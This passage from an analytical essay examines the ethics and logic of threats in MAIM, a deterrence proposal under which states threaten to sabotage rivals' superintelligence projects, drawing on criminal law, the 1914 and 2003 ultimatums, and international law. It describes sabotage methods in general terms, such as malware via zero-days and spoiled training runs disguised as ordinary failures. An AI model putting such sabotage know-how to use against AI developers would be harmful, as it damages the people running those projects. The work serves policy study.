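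Dissenting in *Holloway v. United States*, Thomas (1999) objected that federal criminal law, unlike some state codes, had no general provision defining intent to include conditional intent. Justice Antonin Scalia argued from ordinary English that people do not say they simply intend something when it depends on an event that is not virtually certain and that they hope will not happen. For example, a man whose friend is seriously ill would not say that he intends to go to the friend's funeral next week, but that he intends to go if his friend dies. This is a fair point about usage, and it suggests asking whether a threatener expects its condition to be met and whether it wants that to happen.

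Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law in question. Waxman, Robinson and colleagues illustrate this rule in the government's brief in *Holloway v. U.S.* with examples from a legal treatise. A man who takes his neighbour's property, meaning to return it if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune, is a thief, but a man who means to keep it only if it turns out to be his own is not. They also describe a 1912 case in which an Illinois court upheld convictions for assault with intent to murder, although nobody had fired. The defendants had pointed guns at members of a rival union and threatened to shoot unless they stopped work and took off their overalls, and the workers obeyed.

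These rules cover crimes by individuals, not relations between states. But by the same reasoning, a government that isn't bluffing intends the attack it threatens, even if it would attack only on a condition, so threats against AI projects can't be defended by denying that intention. The carjacking cases also show that an avoidable threat can still be wrongful. Lennon's victims avoided being shot by handing over their keys, which they were entitled to keep. Whether a threat against a superintelligence project resembles carjacking therefore depends on whether a state is entitled to build a superintelligence, which the two sides of the MAIM debate dispute.

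### The test and its signs

Every sincere threatener intends to attack under some condition. That intention is settled if the threatener would attack even if the target held back and offered whatever proof of restraint it reasonably could. This is true whatever the threatener says officially.

Ludwig and Ferrero differ on whether a threatener's intention to strike is still conditional after it concludes that its target crossed the line. On Ludwig's account, an intention is conditional only while the condition is unsettled, so once Masetto is convinced that Giovanni has tried to seduce his fiancée, he simply intends to beat Giovanni. Ferrero thinks the condition remains part of the intention, because Masetto would have to hold back if he learned that he was mistaken. Whichever view is right, a state under suspicion will want to know whether its accuser would call off an attack on learning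 of a mistake.

A threatener can fail the test without lying. It may sincerely prefer to leave restrained rivals alone, yet be so sure of a particular rival's guilt that no evidence the rival could produce would change its mind. The threatener would still consider its intention conditional, but restraint would no longer protect the rival.

Nobody can observe what a government would have done in other circumstances, so an outsider has to look for signs that its threat has become a settled intention to strike. One sign is that the government expects the condition for striking to be met whatever the target does, for example because it has demanded something the target can't deliver. Another is that it would be disappointed if the target complied. Other signs are that it alone judges whether the target has complied, that nobody has worked out how it would stand down, or that its attacks have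 already begun.

The value of each sign depends on how rarely it appears among threateners who would stand down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 30 per cent chance that a threatener's intention is settled, then learns that the threatener will be the sole judge of compliance. If this is true of every threatener with a settled intention and of 95 per cent of the others, the chance rises only to 31 per cent. If he instead learns from a leaked document that the threatener's leaders fear the target will comply, and such documents turn up in 40 per cent of settled cases and 2 per cent of others, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

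Governments usually insist on judging threats to their own security, so a government's insistence on being the sole judge is weak evidence that it intends to strike whatever the target does. The start of an attack is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a state can bomb another to make it withdraw from a province and stop bombing once the other state withdraws.

Even the suspicion of a settled intention weakens a threat. In the earlier example, crossing brought a 60 per cent chance of attack, holding back a 10 per cent chance, and an attack cost the target 100. Let u be the chance, in the target's opinion, that the threatener has already made up its mind and is 60 per cent likely to attack either way. Restraint then lowers the chance of attack by only (1 − u) × 50 percentage points. A target with 30 to gain by crossing holds back only if

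(1 − u) × 50 > 30

so u must be below 0.4. A threatener that mostly means its assurances can therefore fail to deter because its target has read some of its officials' more aggressive speeches.

### Two ultimatums

After a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary's ministers met on 7 July to decide what to do about Serbia. All except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless and that the demands should be severe enough to make refusal almost certain. Three days later the German ambassador reported that Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, would find it very disagreeable if Serbia accepted everything. Tisza gave way the following week.

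The ultimatum reached Belgrade on 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands, including that Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted much of the list, hedged on some points and refused to let Austrian officials join the inquiry. The Austrian envoy had orders to reject anything short of full acceptance, and he left Belgrade by train half an hour after the deadline. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

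Austria-Hungary's leaders expected Serbia to refuse, would have regretted it if Serbia had accepted, and took only minutes to judge the reply. They did leave Serbia one way to avoid war. Before the deadline passed, Berchtold told Russia that even after a break in relations, Serbia could still have peace if it accepted every demand and paid for Austria-Hungary's military preparations. He may have meant it, but he risked little by making the offer if he was sure that Serbia would refuse.

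Historians disagree about how close Serbia came to accepting Austria-Hungary's ultimatum in 1914. Luigi Albertini thought the Serbian government was ready to accept nearly every demand until Russian support made it more resistant. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), regards the reply as a skilfully worded rejection of most of the demands, and considers the ultimatum milder than the one NATO gave Yugoslavia in 1999. Both arguments concern how reasonable the two governments were more than what Vienna would have done if Serbia had accepted every point. Austria-Hungary's allies might then have held it back, since even the partial reply persuaded the German emperor that no reason for war remained. If so, Serbia's compliance would have stopped the attack by embarrassing Austro-Hungarian leaders in front of their allies, although they would still have wanted a war.

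President Bush's ultimatum of 17 March 2003 gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the first bombs fell about an hour and a half after the deadline. Saddam could in principle have met the condition. But in the same speech Bush urged Iraqi soldiers to let coalition forces in peacefully, and his spokesman said the next day that those forces would enter even if Saddam left. Exile might have prevented a battle, but foreign troops would still have occupied the country.

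Historians of the Iraq war argue mostly about when the intention became settled. The minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002 record the head of the intelligence service MI6, just back from Washington, reporting that people there now saw military action as inevitable. The political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that the United States wanted to demonstrate its power after the attacks of September 2001. If so, Iraq could not have satisfied the United States by disarming. Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), concludes from interviews with senior officials that Bush had not made up his mind that summer. He thinks Bush hoped that the threat of force would make Saddam disarm or flee, but never decided clearly whether he wanted disarmament or a new government. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that by early January 2003 Bush was telling his national security adviser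 that they would have to go to war.

If Leffler is right, Bush's intention to strike was still conditional in the autumn of 2002 and had probably settled by the time the inspectors were getting to work. Even while Bush was open to persuasion, restraint would have protected Iraq poorly, because Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed. The military preparations also made waiting harder. By March the United States had a very large force in the Gulf that it could not easily keep there through the summer, and sending it home would have looked like a defeat.

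Preparations for sabotage could have a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies would take only a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Such a flaw becomes useless once the maker fixes it. If a government had hidden malware in a rival's data centre, intending to use it only after a crossing, and then heard that the rival was about to replace its software, it would have to choose between using the malware on a restrained rival and losing it. An ordinary software update might therefore lead the government to attack, even if its original intention was entirely conditional.

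### The wording of MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety state the central claim of MAIM sometimes as a threat of sabotage and sometimes as sabotage itself. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary published online on 5 March 2025, says that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The corresponding sentence in the 14 April version of the full paper says that such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". Later, the paper says that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", which produces "a deterrence dynamic". A Center for AI Safety web page describes bids for dominance as "met with the threat of preventive sabotage", whereas the paper's abstract has only "preventive sabotage". The Center's newsletter predicts that rivals "would likely threaten or employ" preventive sabotage.

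Writers reword their claims for many reasons, so these differences in wording are not evidence of hidden motives, but they would matter a good deal to a state trying to stay safe. If rivals sabotage "competing" projects, a state can be safe only by not competing. If they threaten "destabilizing" projects, it can be safe by avoiding those projects, provided it can identify them. If they disable "threatening" projects, its safety depends on what its rivals find threatening, so the trigger is again belief-based.

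Most of these sentences are forecasts. The people who wrote them don't command any government's hackers, so "states will act" is a prediction in Ferrero's sense, like saying that an invitation would persuade somebody to go. A hydrologist who says that a valley will flood if the villagers build there is giving a warning, but the owner of the dam upstream may be making a threat if he says the same thing. A government that adopted the language of MAIM as official policy would be in the dam owner's position.

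TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an essay announcing the paper, also makes a recommendation. It argues that the United States "must make clear" that any rival's destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". That is advice to issue a conditional threat. The word "retaliation" suggests a response to an attack, but the threat would apply before any attack had taken place. The forecast and the advice succeed in different circumstances. If states began sabotaging each other's projects next year, the forecast would look good, but the threat would have failed as a deterrent.

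A government that adopted MAIM might pass or fail the counterfactual test, depending on which parts it adopted. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, so they want restraint, and a government that shared their aims would not be disappointed by it. They also mention "joint off-switches", which would let states disable a project together. Depending on its design, such a switch could prevent any one government from deciding alone whether a rival had crossed the line. Adding inspections would give a suspected state a way to correct a mistake before an attack.

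But they also say that the standoff needs only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations. A government could therefore adopt the threat without the inspections or the switches. It alone would then judge its rival, on secret evidence, and the rival would have no agreed way to clear itself. Even the fuller version has a gap. The paper's example of an escalation ladder runs from espionage to large attacks on many data centres and threats against assets unrelated to AI, and it includes no step at which the attacks stop because the target has complied. States that wanted the threat to remain conditional would have to add that step themselves.

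### Secret attacks and graduated escalation

Covert sabotage comes just above espionage on the paper's ladder and includes stealing a model, spoiling its training and making chips fail more often. The saboteur gives the developer no warning and tries to stay hidden afterwards. For the targeted project, this is simply an attack, because the developer never received a condition it could have met.

The saboteur may still have a condition in mind. Waxman and colleagues cite an Indiana burglary case in which the court inferred that an intruder had meant to use violence against anyone who surprised him. His intention was conditional, but the people in the house couldn't have known what would provoke him. Likewise, a government might secretly sabotage only projects that had begun fully autonomous research. This policy would pass the counterfactual test, since restraint would have kept those projects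 safe, but it would deter nobody unless other states learned of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat does not depend on attribution, provided that the policy is public and only the operations are secret. Plain-clothes ticket inspectors deter fare-dodgers even though passengers can't identify them, because passengers know the rule and inspectors fine only those without a ticket. If plain-clothes officials secretly took money from passengers' pockets without saying why, honest passengers would have no reason to keep buying tickets. Anonymous sabotage therefore deters if states know what triggers it and see that restrained projects generally escape it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, since they want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge.

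Their other suggestion, that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line, works only if the rival recognises the attack, which the Iranians failed to do with Stuxnet. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some forms of sabotage partly because they are hard to recognise. They say the unpredictable results of ordinary training runs provide "cover to many cyberattacks". To use invented numbers, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody is sabotaging it, and that its runs fail 10 per cent of the time without sabotage and 40 per cent of the time with it. After one failed run, it should think sabotage 50 per cent likely. The figure would reach 94 per cent only after three failures in a row, assuming that ordinary faults occur independently, and the developer would still have received no demand.

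A saboteur can explain its attack to the victim privately, so that the victim can comply without public humiliation. In 2018, according to press reports, US Cyber Command sent messages to individual Russian operatives, telling them that it had identified them and was tracking their work. A government could do the same after spoiling a training run, and say which research had to stop. An early attack can therefore work as a message if it closely follows a particular act, comes with an explanation, and isn't repeated once the act stops, though by then the threat has become compellence.

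Stopping can be hard to communicate too. In May 1965 the United States paused its bombing of North Vietnam for several days and tried to deliver a note through the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow, saying it would watch for a response. The embassy sent the note back. The bombing resumed and continued, with further pauses, until 1968. Each side had good reasons to distrust the other. An unexplained pause in cyberattacks would be harder to notice than a pause in bombing.

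Graduated attacks can also produce the evidence used to justify the next one. A developer that discovers sabotage will probably tighten its security, move some work elsewhere and tell outsiders less. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this hardening as confirmation of hostile intentions when the state also disregards negotiations and earlier attacks. If a saboteur treated precautions alone as confirmation, almost any response to its first attack would lead to a second. It would then expect the condition for an attack to be met whatever the target did, even if none of its officials had ever decided to strike a restrained state. A rule that precautions taken after an attack do not count as crossing the line would help prevent this.

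### Whether the label changes what is permitted

Supporters of a threat sometimes suggest that calling it deterrence makes it acceptable, because a successful threat harms nobody. Philosophers debated this argument at length in the case of nuclear weapons. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* examines a strategic view that dates from the 1950s. The view's supporters conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and argued that this was exactly why a threat to retaliate could be rational.

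In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka described situations that seem to contradict the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of launching an attack that would do 500 units of harm. If a state sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but retaliation would do a further 1,000 units of harm and help nobody. The intention reduces the expected harm from 100 units to 15, of which 5 come from the attack and 10 from the retaliation. Forming the intention therefore looks right, though carrying it out would be wrong. Kavka added that a good and rational person might be unable to form such an intention, because she knows that she would have every reason not to act on it when the time came.

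People who keep the principle must condemn more than the final act. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin assumes that using nuclear weapons would be impermissible and asks what follows for possessing them, threatening to use them and conditionally intending to use them. One reason for his assumption is that fallout would harm citizens of countries not involved in the war.

Kavka's problem does not arise in the same form for sabotage. Sabotaging a project that has crossed the line can still prevent the harm, so a government has a reason to carry out its threat and can form the intention without difficulty. If the sabotage would be justified, the conditional intention is justified too, without appeal to Kavka's paradox. If the sabotage would be wrong, supporters could try Kavka's argument that the intention is worthwhile because it will probably never lead to action. That argument is much weaker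 for a government that would gain from acting and might do so on poor evidence. Supporters would also have to count the harm to restrained states that the government expected to hit by mistake, because it would knowingly put them at risk even though it did not intend to hit them.

International law is stricter about conditional threats than Kavka was. The United Nations Charter forbids using or threatening force, except in self-defence. In paragraph 47 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force in the stated circumstances would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is illegal too. Its example was a threat of force to make another state follow or avoid certain political or economic paths. China could argue that a threat to bomb its data centres fits that description.

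Lawyers disagree about how destructive a cyberattack must be to count as a use of force. Bombing a power station plainly qualifies. Covertly spoiling a training run might not, though it could still violate the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The legal position may therefore differ from one step of escalation to the next.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is self-defence, and a "proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack. Many lawyers would also allow a state to act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would allow it to act against a capability that a rival might misuse later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Hendrycks and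 Khoja could answer that a superintelligence might leave its victims no later chance to defend themselves. The International Court of Justice left some room for such arguments in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. The argument is stronger for a strike on a recursion near completion than for a strike over a purchase of chips.

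An older dispute bears on whether a saboteur has to warn its target. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In a letter that lawyers still quote on self-defence, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, called on Britain to show that the danger had left it no choice of means and no time to deliberate, and that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless. By that standard, a government that sabotaged an AI project would have to explain why it had not first asked the rival to stop. It could say that a warning would have given the rival time to protect the project, which is the usual reason for striking unannounced. But if the rival would have stopped when asked, the sabotage was unnecessary, and the government could not justify it as self-defence.
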